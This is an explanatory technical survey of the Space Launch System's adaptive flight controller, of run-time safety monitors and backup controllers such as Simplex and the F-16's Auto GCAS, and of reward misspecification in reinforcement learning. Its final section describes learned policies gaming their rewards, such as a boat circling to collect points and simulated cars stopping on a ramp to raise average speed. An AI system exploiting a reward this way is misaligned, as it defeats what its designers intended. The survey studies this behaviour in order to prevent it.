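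The multiplier's floor of 0.5 should have allowed the engineers to raise the gain to 8.4 times the design value, but the multiplier reached that floor at 7.5 times, with the motor already at its voltage limit. In a run at 7.2 times, the multiplier stayed close to the floor most of the time but jumped up sporadically, which sent the motor in and out of saturation. NASA had seen the same behaviour in simulations of the rocket, where it appeared harmless.

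### What changed since the MH-96

Orr and VanZwieten based their design on the X-15's adaptive autopilot, the MH-96, and kept its reference model and its filter for detecting oscillation. The main difference is that the MH-96 raised its gain until an oscillation appeared, whereas the rocket's multiplier returns to 1 when the filter detects none. Only a tracking error can raise it above 1, and the ceiling limits the gain to twice the conventional value.

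Because the rocket's filters are digital, a large command cannot overload the electronics and hide an oscillation, as it could on the X-15. The engines' actuators can still reach their maximum speed, but the designers treat the resulting oscillation as one of the conditions that should lower the multiplier. They also made it possible to switch off the adaptation or remove it from the software and still have a complete conventional controller.

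The new design is still vulnerable to noise. On the Langley cart, vibration from an unknown source lay within the frequency range that the filter was set to flag as dangerous. A slight increase in the loop's gain amplified this noise, and the multiplier dropped substantially when it should have stayed near 1. Noise had lowered the MH-96's gain in much the same way. Pei and Rothhaar fixed the problem on the cart by moving the threshold from 2.2 to 6.8 cycles per second, just below the frequency at which the cart actually became unstable. The floor of 0.5 limits how far the multiplier can drop, but on a rocket with 6 decibels of margin, a false alarm could still remove all of its protection against toppling.

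### Testing something that should rarely act

A controller designed to do very little in normal conditions is hard to test. NASA's usual method is to simulate thousands of flights with random variations in wind, weight and thrust, but the conventional controller can handle those variations, so the adaptive multiplier hardly moves. Wall, Orr and VanZwieten (2014), in *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, show 2,000 such runs, in which adaptation was minimal in pitch and greatest in roll. To make the adaptive law respond, they had to invent much worse cases, such as an engine forced to the limit of its travel in severe winds while the rocket was less stable than expected.

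In 2013 the adaptive law flew on the F/A-18 that NASA had used for its earlier adaptive tests. Dynamic inversion made the fighter respond in pitch like the slow, heavy rocket, while the rocket's own software steered it. SpaceNews reported more than 40 tests over two days in November, each lasting up to 70 seconds. The campaign covered 95 rocket-like trajectories. Some trajectories included simulated faults. On others the pilot steered by hand, to test whether a human and the adaptive law would interfere with each other, as had happened on the F-15.

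The most convincing test used a real vibration of the F/A-18's fuselage, which bends about 9.5 times a second. The aircraft's normal software filters this frequency out. Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues explain in *In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode* that the engineers measured the bending on the first flight, then designed a filter that amplified it until the control loop became unstable. The adaptive law suppressed the oscillation, the first time an adaptive controller had done this in flight on a crewed vehicle. However, the engineers had adjusted the instability so that the multiplier had enough range to correct it. The flight therefore shows that the mechanism works on a real structure, but gives little evidence of how often a real fault would fall within its range.

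From 2014 to 2016, NASA's independent engineering centre and the rocket's own team studied whether the law could make the rocket unstable. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall (2017), in *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, set out what each method could and could not establish:

| Method | What it established | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov proof | With some changes to the law, the terms that raise the multiplier and return it to 1 push the rocket towards stability | The term that lowers the multiplier |
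| Worst-case gain changes | How far the multiplier could vary over time without destabilising a healthy rocket | How the law actually moves the multiplier |
| Fixed multipliers from 0.5 to 2 | Some loss of stability margin on a healthy rocket | Changes in the multiplier during flight |
| Extreme simulated cases | Performance well outside the design range | Failures that nobody thought of |

The Lyapunov proof also left out the limits on the engines' movement and on the multiplier. The team analysed the term that lowers the multiplier using describing functions, the technique that Orr and his co-workers applied to the X-15's last flight. This analysis helped the engineers choose the settings and remove some unintended behaviour that had appeared in simulation.

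To measure the benefit, the team raised or lowered the gain in a detailed simulation until the rocket became unstable, with and without adaptation. Adaptation added about 5 decibels of margin on average, nearly doubling it. Five decibels is a factor of 1.8, so a rocket that could tolerate a gain twice as high as intended without adaptation could tolerate one about 3.6 times as high with it. This may somewhat overstate the benefit, because a simulated rocket could fly through a brief period of instability and still count as stable.

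### Artemis I and Artemis II

The Space Launch System first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. NASA had once enabled the adaptation only until the two solid-fuel boosters separated, but on this flight it stayed active until the main engines shut down. The multiplier remained within 10 per cent of 1 except in yaw between 110 and 130 seconds after lift-off, when the boosters were burning out. The boosters rarely lose thrust at exactly the same rate, so NASA had expected the multiplier to respond then, and the response was well within the range its simulations had predicted.

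After the boosters separated, the multiplier was more active in roll than those simulations had indicated, probably because of friction in the bearings on which the main engines swivel. Wall, Russell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Flight Performance and Stability of Space Launch System Core Stage* that engineers had long left this friction out of their simpler models because they assumed engine vibration made it negligible. The contractor's original plan relied on those models alone. NASA's flight control team insisted on swivelling the engines while they fired on a test stand, which revealed the friction.

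Friction matters most for small movements. When the actuator pushes, the structure behind it flexes, and the engine turns late and too little, or not at all. The controller's real gain therefore falls as its commands get smaller, which can sustain a slow limit cycle on an unstable rocket. NASA found that this could happen if friction and structural flexibility were both near the edge of their estimated ranges. NASA accepted the risk for the first flight because the oscillation would be small. The flight data contained no clear limit cycle, only small movements at about the expected frequency. When the engineers added friction to the simulation, the multiplier's extra activity in roll appeared there too.

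The adaptive law responded slightly to the symptoms of the friction but did not identify it or correct the model. People found the cause through a ground test and months of analysis.

Artemis II launched four astronauts on 1 April 2026 and took them around the Moon. Before the flight, NASA (2025) listed changes to the rocket, including better navigation, fins to smooth the airflow and earlier booster separation, but none to the adaptive law. The law had been part of the standard software for over a decade, so it probably flew again. NASA (2026) reported in an early assessment that the rocket placed the crew's spacecraft accurately on its intended path, but gave no values for the multiplier and did not confirm that the adaptation was on.

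Even if it was, two successful launches are weak evidence that the law is harmless. A fault that destroyed one rocket in ten would still allow two successes in a row 81 per cent of the time. The launches are even weaker evidence that the law can rescue a rocket, because the multiplier was close to 1 and so barely changed the conventional controller's commands. Neither flight tested the multiplier near its limits, where the Langley cart behaved erratically. The evidence that the law can rescue a vehicle still comes from simulations, a fighter and a pole on a cart, and engineers chose the fault in all of them.

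## Backup controllers and safety filters, 1990s to 2026

NASA kept its rocket's adaptive multiplier between half and twice the conventional gain, so its engineers could study the extremes without predicting every adjustment. Engineers use a broader version of this idea for controllers they cannot fully verify, such as large neural networks. They add a simpler component that can overrule the controller, and verify that component instead. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls this run-time assurance, because the checking happens while the machine is running.

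The primary controller, which operates inside these bounds, can be a neural network, an adaptive controller or a human. The safety guarantee does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the safety analysis. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that the method is no substitute for some initial confidence in the primary controller.

### A verified backup and a switch

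Lui Sha and his co-workers developed the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It combines a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simple verified backup, and a monitor that hands control to the backup when the system nears an unsafe state. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) cites the Boeing 777, whose flight-control software contains a sophisticated new controller and a secondary one derived from the older 747. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

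The monitor has to switch while the backup can still rescue the machine. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can take off 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 · 8) = 25 metres

At 10 metres from the wall, the car has not yet broken the rule against hitting it, but no controller can prevent the crash. So the monitor has to check whether the car is following the rule and whether the backup could still prevent the car from breaking it.

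If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks. Each time, the monitor predicts the car's position at the next check and brakes immediately if fewer than 25 metres would then remain. It therefore takes over 25 to 27 metres from the wall, and the car stops just short of it. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car would need 50 metres to stop and would hit the wall at about 14 metres per second.

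A formula gives the car's safe states in advance. For a more complicated machine, engineers may find no such formula, or only one that restricts the primary controller more than necessary. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted next state. It allows the primary controller's action only if the simulation ends in a safe state, such as a car at rest or an aircraft circling clear of obstacles. This takes more computing during operation, and longer manoeuvres make the prediction more sensitive to errors.

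Mehmood et al. (2021) used a similar check to avoid needing a verified backup. In their Black-Box Simplex architecture, the backup controller proposes a sequence of commands, and the monitor stores it if it is safe. If a later proposal fails the check, the machine carries out the stored sequence. The backup can be a neural network too, because a bad proposal only makes the machine use an earlier sequence that passed. Engineers still have to trust the monitor and its model of the machine.

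Switching between controllers can also be rough. If the monitor returns control as soon as the machine is safe, the primary controller may steer straight back towards the danger, and control then switches rapidly between it and the backup. This wears out actuators and jolts passengers. Some designs therefore keep the backup active until the machine meets a separate condition for returning control.

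### Changing the action as little as possible

A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It is a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In the simplest version, a filter between the controller and the machine requires

h′ ≥ −α·h

where h′ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The safety margin h may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not shrink at all. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the primary controller proposed.

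Take a machine whose position x changes at whatever speed u the controller commands, so that x′ = u, and suppose x must not exceed 1. With h = 1 − x and α = 2, the condition becomes

u ≤ 2·(1 − x)

If the controller always proposes a speed of 1, the filter doesn't change it until x reaches 0.5. The filter cuts the speed to 0.2 at x = 0.9 and to 0.02 at x = 0.99, so the machine slows as it approaches the limit and never crosses it. The filter doesn't change proposals to move away from the limit.

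The car needs a different function, because its pedals change its speed before they change its distance from the wall. If d is the distance in metres, a suitable choice is h = 16·d − v², which reaches zero when the remaining distance equals the stopping distance. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the main difficulty of the method is finding a function that leaves the controller plenty of room. Engineers have found such functions for several real machines, including walking robots, a Segway and the Robotarium, a swarm of small robots that researchers can operate remotely.

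### Wrong models and missing constraints

The filter's guarantee holds for the model, so an error in the model can carry the real machine over the limit. Suppose a steady drift that nobody modelled pushes the machine towards the limit, so that x′ = u + 0.3. At x = 1 the filter permits a speed of zero, but the machine keeps moving. If the controller goes on proposing a speed of 1, the machine settles where the filter's command cancels the drift:

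2·(1 − x) + 0.3 = 0, so x = 1.15

The filter does push back, but only after the machine has crossed the limit. A designer who suspects a drift can choose a larger α or subtract an allowance from the permitted speed. The table gives the position at which the machine settles in each case:

| Filter | No drift | Drift of 0.3 | Drift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 2·(1 − x) | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| u ≤ 10·(1 − x) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
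| u ≤ 2·(1 − x) − 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The larger α reduces the overshoot but makes the filter act later, which is risky if the computer is slow. If the computer updates only five times a second, the filter with α = 10 allows a proposed speed of 1 at x = 0.9, and the machine reaches 1.1 by the next update, even without drift. The allowance keeps the machine within the limit for any drift up to 0.3, but the machine loses 15 per cent of its range when there is no drift. To use the allowance, the designer must also know how large the drift can be.

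The filter could instead estimate the drift while the machine runs. *Safe Learning and Control with 𝓛1-Adaptation* (Hovakimyan, 2021) proposes putting an adaptive controller around a learned one. The adaptive controller compares the machine's actual motion with a prediction, attributes the difference to model error and corrects for it. A low-pass filter removes the fast part of the correction, since fast corrections had made earlier adaptive controllers fragile. The designer must still supply bounds on the model error and on how quickly it can change. In flights of a Learjet with adjustable dynamics, the adaptive controller restored safe and consistent handling. A human pilot flew the aircraft, so these flights are only indirect evidence that the adaptive controller can make a learned controller safe.

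Even a perfect estimate of the drift would not help the filter enforce a constraint that nobody wrote down. The example has an upper limit on position but no lower one. So at x = 0.1, the filter leaves a proposed speed of −5 unchanged, even if positions below zero would wreck the machine.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

In autumn 2014 the US Air Force began installing a safety system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters, with the pilot as the primary controller. Auto GCAS predicts the path of a single backup manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. If the path comes too close to the terrain on a stored map, the system carries out the manoeuvre. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in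 under ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers gave the backup system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly to recover. It must also detect its own faults, because a failed navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. If the developers had omitted one of these conditions, the backup could have caused an accident.

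The ban on interference mattered because pilots can turn the system off, an option that made them trust it more. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should not act until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery that would clear the ground. At the average rate of descent in the 2016 dive, an aircraft loses about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. A larger buffer would protect better against errors in the map or the model, but pilots who found it annoying might turn the system off.

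### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The Air Force has also let AI agents fly a modified F-16, the X-62A VISTA. In December 2022 the agents performed advanced fighter manoeuvres on 12 test flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. A safety pilot aboard could take control, and so served as both monitor and backup. ADBR, a defence magazine, reported that the team had no major issues but that some results differed from the simulations.

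The agents later flew dogfights. FlightGlobal reports that a safety pilot is always aboard when the X-62A flies autonomously. On 3 May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the front seat during parts of a simulated dogfight. According to the Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls on that flight. None of these accounts gives the total number of times safety pilots took over from the agents during the programme.

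By February 2026, students at the Air Force's test pilot school had flown missile-evading agents through more than 100 test points, the individual conditions in a flight-test plan. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin's engineers corrected the code and loaded it onto the aircraft within hours. Few civil aircraft makers could change a certified controller that quickly. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* describes a later campaign in which agents used live infrared data to make 27 interceptions over eight flights.

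Another campaign came closer to testing a safety filter. According to Aerospace Testing International, it added a third-party agent to the aircraft's computer and tested improved rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits that its user had set. Unlike such rules, a safety pilot can react to a danger that nobody listed, but the Air Force intends to use the technology on uncrewed aircraft, which will have no safety pilot.

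### What certification asks of a controller

Civil aviation authorities want far stronger evidence than a test programme can supply. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the most serious failures may occur no more than once per billion flight hours. To demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence through flight testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate those hours. Certification therefore relies heavily on evidence about the design.

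In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, describes the evidence used to certify a conventional controller. Engineers first show that the control law is stable on a model of the aircraft. They add gain and phase margins to cover differences between the model and the real aircraft, such as dents, dirt and an uneven load. They then show that the software does exactly what its specification requires, that it is deterministic, and that they can trace each part of it to a requirement. They check the result with flight tests.

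An adaptive controller makes most of the guidance hard to satisfy. Because it learns part of its model in flight, engineers cannot verify it beforehand against a fixed model. Its learning mechanism and its ordinary control law share the same task and may interfere with each other. Rushby thought advanced control theory could overcome both problems. The guidance also expected the software to be a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm, which control theory would not make it.

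Adaptive controllers are also difficult to certify for damaged aircraft, although saving such aircraft is one of the main arguments for using them. Certification needs a statement of the damage that the controller can handle, and Rushby considered it almost impossible to write a useful one. Even "the loss of part of one surface" doesn't specify whether the part came off cleanly or is still flapping. An aircraft could use a conventional controller and switch to an adaptive one after damage, but Rushby believed that nobody could certify an automatic switch and that pilots would never use a manual one.

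He found Simplex more promising for undamaged aircraft. A conventional airliner may need as many as 30 sets of gains for different flight conditions, and engineers have to certify each set and the transitions between them. If an adaptive controller did the routine flying, the certified backup would only have to be safe, so it could be cruder and use far fewer sets. After damage, however, the backup's limits might block the unusual actions that could save the aircraft. Someone would then have to remove the limits, which brings back the problem of the switch. Simplex is therefore much better suited to a controller that improves ordinary flight than to one meant for emergencies its designers could not describe.

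### The rules in late 2026

Europe does not yet have binding rules specific to learned controllers in aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) handles individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that the ordinary rules do not adequately cover. By May 2023, EASA was applying its first two concept papers on AI through these conditions. The current edition, Issue 02 of March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them under their oversight. EASA states that this edition is not definitive guidance, but applicants can use it to prepare for certification until formal rules exist. One of the agency's projects is a system that detects other air traffic, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. The system helps the crew see but does not fly the aircraft.

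Reinforcement learning entered the guidance only in June 2026, when EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 for comment. The draft also covers advanced automation, in which a human may be remote or absent. The formal rules are further behind. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, according to its paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes these as a general framework that a second proposal will apply to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet answered the public comments, and the second proposal was still to come.

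The EU's AI Act does not directly fill the gap. Its obligations for AI safety components in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, and it relies mainly on aviation legislation to cover civil aviation, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

The aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to address the traceability problem that Rushby described. Engineers can trace conventional code back to a requirement, but no requirement corresponds to an individual weight in a neural network. Under the draft, developers would supply evidence about the training data, the learning process and the measured performance. According to the two bodies' presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not adapt afterwards, which excludes adaptive controllers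 and policies trained by reinforcement learning.

The draft also goes only up to assurance level C, two levels below the one for software whose failure could be catastrophic. A verified backup might bring some learned components within that limit by making their failures less serious. A separate ASTM standard, F3269, already covers run-time assurance on uncrewed aircraft. Its first version was based on Simplex, and its second also allows other kinds of filter.

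SAE and EUROCAE had planned to publish their standard in June 2026. In late October it was still a draft, and the target date on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page was 31 December 2026. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027.

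## Rewards that leave something out, 2016 to 2026

A safety filter enforces only the limits that someone has written down. A reward has the same weakness, because reinforcement learning searches for a policy that scores well on the written reward, whether or not that reward captures everything the designers wanted.

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which described a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coast Runners. According to DeepMind (2020), the boat was supposed to finish the race as quickly as possible, and the program received a reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to steer in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

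Suppose a boat earns 50 points for finishing a race and 10 for each block it hits. If it finishes in one minute and hits ten blocks on the way, it scores 150. If it instead circles and hits three blocks every ten seconds, it reaches 150 points in 50 seconds and keeps scoring. A learning algorithm that settles on circling has done its job, because circling earns more reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, although Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, object that the name implies that the program is at fault when the fault is in the reward.

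Such faults have three main causes. The reward may lack a term for something people care about, give its terms the wrong weights, or measure a proxy that matches the real goal only while the plant behaves normally.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

The points for the green blocks were a shaping reward, an extra payment for steps that seem to lead towards the goal. Designers use shaping because a program that earns nothing before the finish line may never find it. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns an extra

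F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor that makes later rewards count for less. When we add up these extras over a run of T moves, discounting each one, all the intermediate potentials cancel. What remains is

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀). A policy cannot change where the run starts, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's score and does not change their ranking.

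For the boat, the potential could be the negative of the distance left to the finish. With γ = 1, 10 metres of progress would earn 10 points and drifting back 10 metres would lose them, so a full circle would earn nothing. But because this kind of shaping preserves the ranking of policies, it also preserves any mistakes in the original reward.

Few designers of driving rewards took this precaution. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found shaping in 13. They examined eight of those closely, and none separated the shaping from the true reward or offered such a guarantee. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

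### Missing terms

If a reward omits something, the policy is optimised without regard to it. Any resulting harm is called a negative side effect, such as a driverless car soaking pedestrians because its objective doesn't include them. The harm can be severe because the omitted thing often competes with the rewarded one for the same resource. For example, if a pump supplies two tanks and the reward counts only the level in the first, the best policy deprives the second of flow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) showed that, under certain economic assumptions, optimising a reward with missing features can make the true outcome arbitrarily bad.

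One general remedy is to penalise the controller for any impact on its surroundings. Knox and colleagues warn that this shares some of the problems of shaping. The pump, for example, cannot work without changing the water levels.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) systematically tested omissions and other faults in rewards. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained policies on them, and scored the policies on a "true" reward not used in training. In one task, the policy chose an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The training reward counted only the risk to the patient's health. The true reward was based on the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits, because a poorer patient might choose the cheapest plan.

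Larger neural networks reduced the health risk further but gave more insulin. An emergency visit costs $1,350 and insulin costs $0.32 a unit, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall.

Whether that is a failure depends on whose wishes define the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same patient simulator but made health the true goal, with a faulty reward that prioritized saving money. A policy that spends heavily to protect the patient would do badly in the first study and well in the second.

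A reward can also omit a controller's main purpose. The Industrial Benchmark is a simulated plant with three adjustable settings (velocity, gain and shift). Its standard reward only penalizes energy consumption and wear, which the benchmark calls fatigue. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a controller to bring the plant's output from 50 to 70 and hold it there. The standard reward gives no credit for reaching 70, so if the move increases energy consumption or wear, the best policy is to do nothing.

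The standard reward that Gu and colleagues call flawed was written for a different task, and the omission appeared when the reward was kept unchanged for a new one. In *Introduction to the "Industrial Benchmark"* (2016), the setpoint is an outside influence that the controller cannot change. *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (2017) explains that lowering the operating cost raises fatigue by design, so the original task has a real trade-off.

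The obvious alternative is to reward accuracy alone:

R = −(70 − output)²

This reward has no penalty for energy use, wear or abrupt movements of the controls. A policy can therefore throw the controls from one extreme to the other to remove an error slightly sooner, which engineers call bang-bang control. Gu and colleagues describe two failures, violent control movements and an output that never settles, but they took both from earlier work and did not test them. The missing penalty explains why the controls would move violently but does not fully explain why the output would never settle, because an output that keeps swinging past 70 also loses reward.

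### Wrong weights

Gu and colleagues repaired the reward by combining all three aims, which meant choosing weights for quantities on very different scales. The raw squared error could reach about 4,900, while consumption was around 400. They settled on

R = −[ ((70 − output)/10)² + 0.005·consumption + 0.005·fatigue ]

At the starting output of 50, the penalty is 4 points for the error and 2 for a consumption of 400. Near the setpoint the error term is almost zero, so the other two terms determine which policy scores higher. The best policy is still a compromise, as in the heated room. If each extra unit of output raised consumption by 4, the best policy would stop at an output of 69.

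Each of three learning algorithms produced 50 policies. Even with the repaired reward, a typical policy trained with DDPG swung the controls violently and never settled, so the reward was not the only cause of oscillation. The best policies, trained with TD3, found economical values for gain and shift. Other TD3 runs got stuck, including one that drove the output to 100.

Gu and colleagues then fixed gain and shift at the values TD3 had found and used a PID controller for the velocity. This combination scored −203.46, against −204.92 for the best learned policy and −291.56 for a PID controller with gain and shift left at neutral. Both learned values were at the ends of their ranges, so an ordinary search over constant settings might have found them too. The plant was simulated. The researchers' employer, Liveline Technologies, paid for the study.

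Designers can also let users change the reward's weights after training. *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data* (2023) describes such a policy, trained for the same benchmark. A higher weight on fatigue reduced wear and raised consumption, as it should. This helps an owner whose priorities change, but only among the terms already in the reward.

Reward weights are hardest to choose when an outcome is rare and very bad. Knox and colleagues examined how published driving rewards score crashes by comparing a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher score.

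Their second test finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. If p is the probability of a successful trip, this happens when

score(parked) = p·score(success) + (1 − p)·score(crash)

Suppose a reward gives 100 points for a completed trip, in proportion to the distance covered, and deducts 100 for a crash. Staying parked scores 0, and a crash halfway scores 50 − 100 = −50. If all crashes happen halfway, driving scores better on average than staying parked unless at least two trips in three end in a crash. To make driving score better only when crashes are more than 100,000 km apart on average, with trips of 10 km, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 100 points to about a million.

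Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as drunk Americans aged 16 or 17, based on Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for those drivers. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The figures describe the rewards, and the researchers did not drive any cars to obtain them.

A huge crash penalty might teach an untrained controller never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value.

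### Proxies that fail under pressure

The traffic task in Pan and colleagues' study shows how a sensible measure can stop working. Simulated cars join a highway from a ramp. The policy controls some of them, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The true goal includes short journey times, but the reward measures average speed instead.

In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed means shorter journeys, but a reward based on average speed can be higher when one car never joins the road. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and would have to slow to 18 to let another car join. If it joins, the average speed is 18. If it stops on the ramp for ever, its passenger never arrives, but the average is 20·20/21, or about 19.

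Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Beyond a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so average speed jumped and journey times rose sharply. Five of the nine faulty rewards led to lower true performance as the networks grew, and the drop was sudden in all of these except the insulin task. The other four rewards, including one that penalized acceleration too little, caused no such decline.

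The precision of the policy's actions mattered as well as the size of its network. When Pan and colleagues let the policy in the traffic task choose its accelerations more precisely, its average score on the written reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. Finer control could therefore reveal a fault in the written reward that had not shown up with coarser control.

Sudden drops are a problem for designers who judge a reward by watching the policy it produces. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by hand until the trained policy behaved well. A reward chosen this way suits the algorithm and training length used in the trials, but Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final policy for longer.

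### When two rewards can never conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer could optimise a proxy without risk. They call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, raising the score on one reward can never lower it on the other.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot can only clean a room or leave it uncleaned. Wrong weights can also be harmless: if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, giving 1 point for each never reverses the owner's ranking. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the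 attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, though the owner values them at 2.5 and 3.

The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom. One policy cleans only the attic, 60 per cent of the time, while another cleans the attic 50 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.6 against 0.5), even though the second is better by the owner's scores (1.5 against 0.6).

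Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If the designer allows all randomised policies, two rewards that never conflict must rank every policy identically, unless one of them gives all policies the same score. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and small changes to a randomised policy can shift these frequencies in any feasible direction. If two rewards weight the frequencies differently, some small change raises one score and lowers the other. Allowing only policies with near-optimal proxy scores does not help, because small changes in every direction are still possible.

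With a finite list of policies, a safe proxy that differs from the true reward usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected an earlier condition for this that was too loose, by requiring that the policies' frequencies not all lie on one straight line. With two policies, for instance, a reward can only put them in the right order, reverse them or score them equally, so there is no useful alternative to the true reward.

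The theorem is stricter than most engineers need, because a conflict between two policies counts under it even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, and Pan and colleagues' four harmless rewards support this. In practice, a designer who cannot write the exact reward therefore has to restrict the policies or the optimisation.

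### A penalty or a constraint

One way to restrict the policies is to take a requirement out of the reward and make it a constraint. Let J_R(π) be the expected total reward of policy π and J_C(π) the expected total of some cost, such as time spent outside a temperature limit. Constrained reinforcement learning solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the largest acceptable cost. Algorithms often work with the Lagrangian, which combines the two:

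L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·[J_C(π) − d], with λ ≥ 0

For any fixed λ, maximising L is the same as using an ordinary penalty with weight λ. In the constrained problem, however, the algorithm chooses λ. It raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·[J_C(π) − d])

Here η sets the size of each adjustment.

In the heated room, a fixed penalty and a constraint can lead to different policies. It is zero degrees outside, and the designer wants to keep the room at 18 degrees or more with as little power as possible. The fixed penalty counts each degree below 18 as equal to 0.3 kW of heating. If the room is well insulated, a kilowatt adds 5 degrees, so each degree takes 0.2 kW and the best policy heats to 18. If the room is leaky, each degree takes 0.4 kW, which is more than the penalty it avoids, so the best policy switches the heating off and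 lets the room fall to zero. With a constraint, the penalty per degree, λ, rises above 0.4 in the leaky room and the heating comes back on.

To set a constraint, the designer only has to decide what is acceptable, whereas choosing a good penalty weight requires knowing how much each degree matters on the real plant. But if the heater is too weak to bring the leaky room to 18 degrees, λ rises indefinitely, much as the gain did in Rohrs's simulations. The policy can also break the limit during training, before λ is large enough. Even after training, it can break the limit badly on a few runs if it does well on the others, because the constraint applies to an expected total. The safety filters on aircraft and robots check individual actions instead.

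*Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2025) tested the effect of blocking impossible actions in a simulated recycling plant. Policies chose how to sort material and when to press it into bales. In one version, they could choose impossible actions, such as using a press that was already busy, but doing so only wasted a turn. All the trained policies ended with negative scores. When the software blocked the impossible actions, the scores became positive. A set of fixed rules beat every learned policy in both versions.

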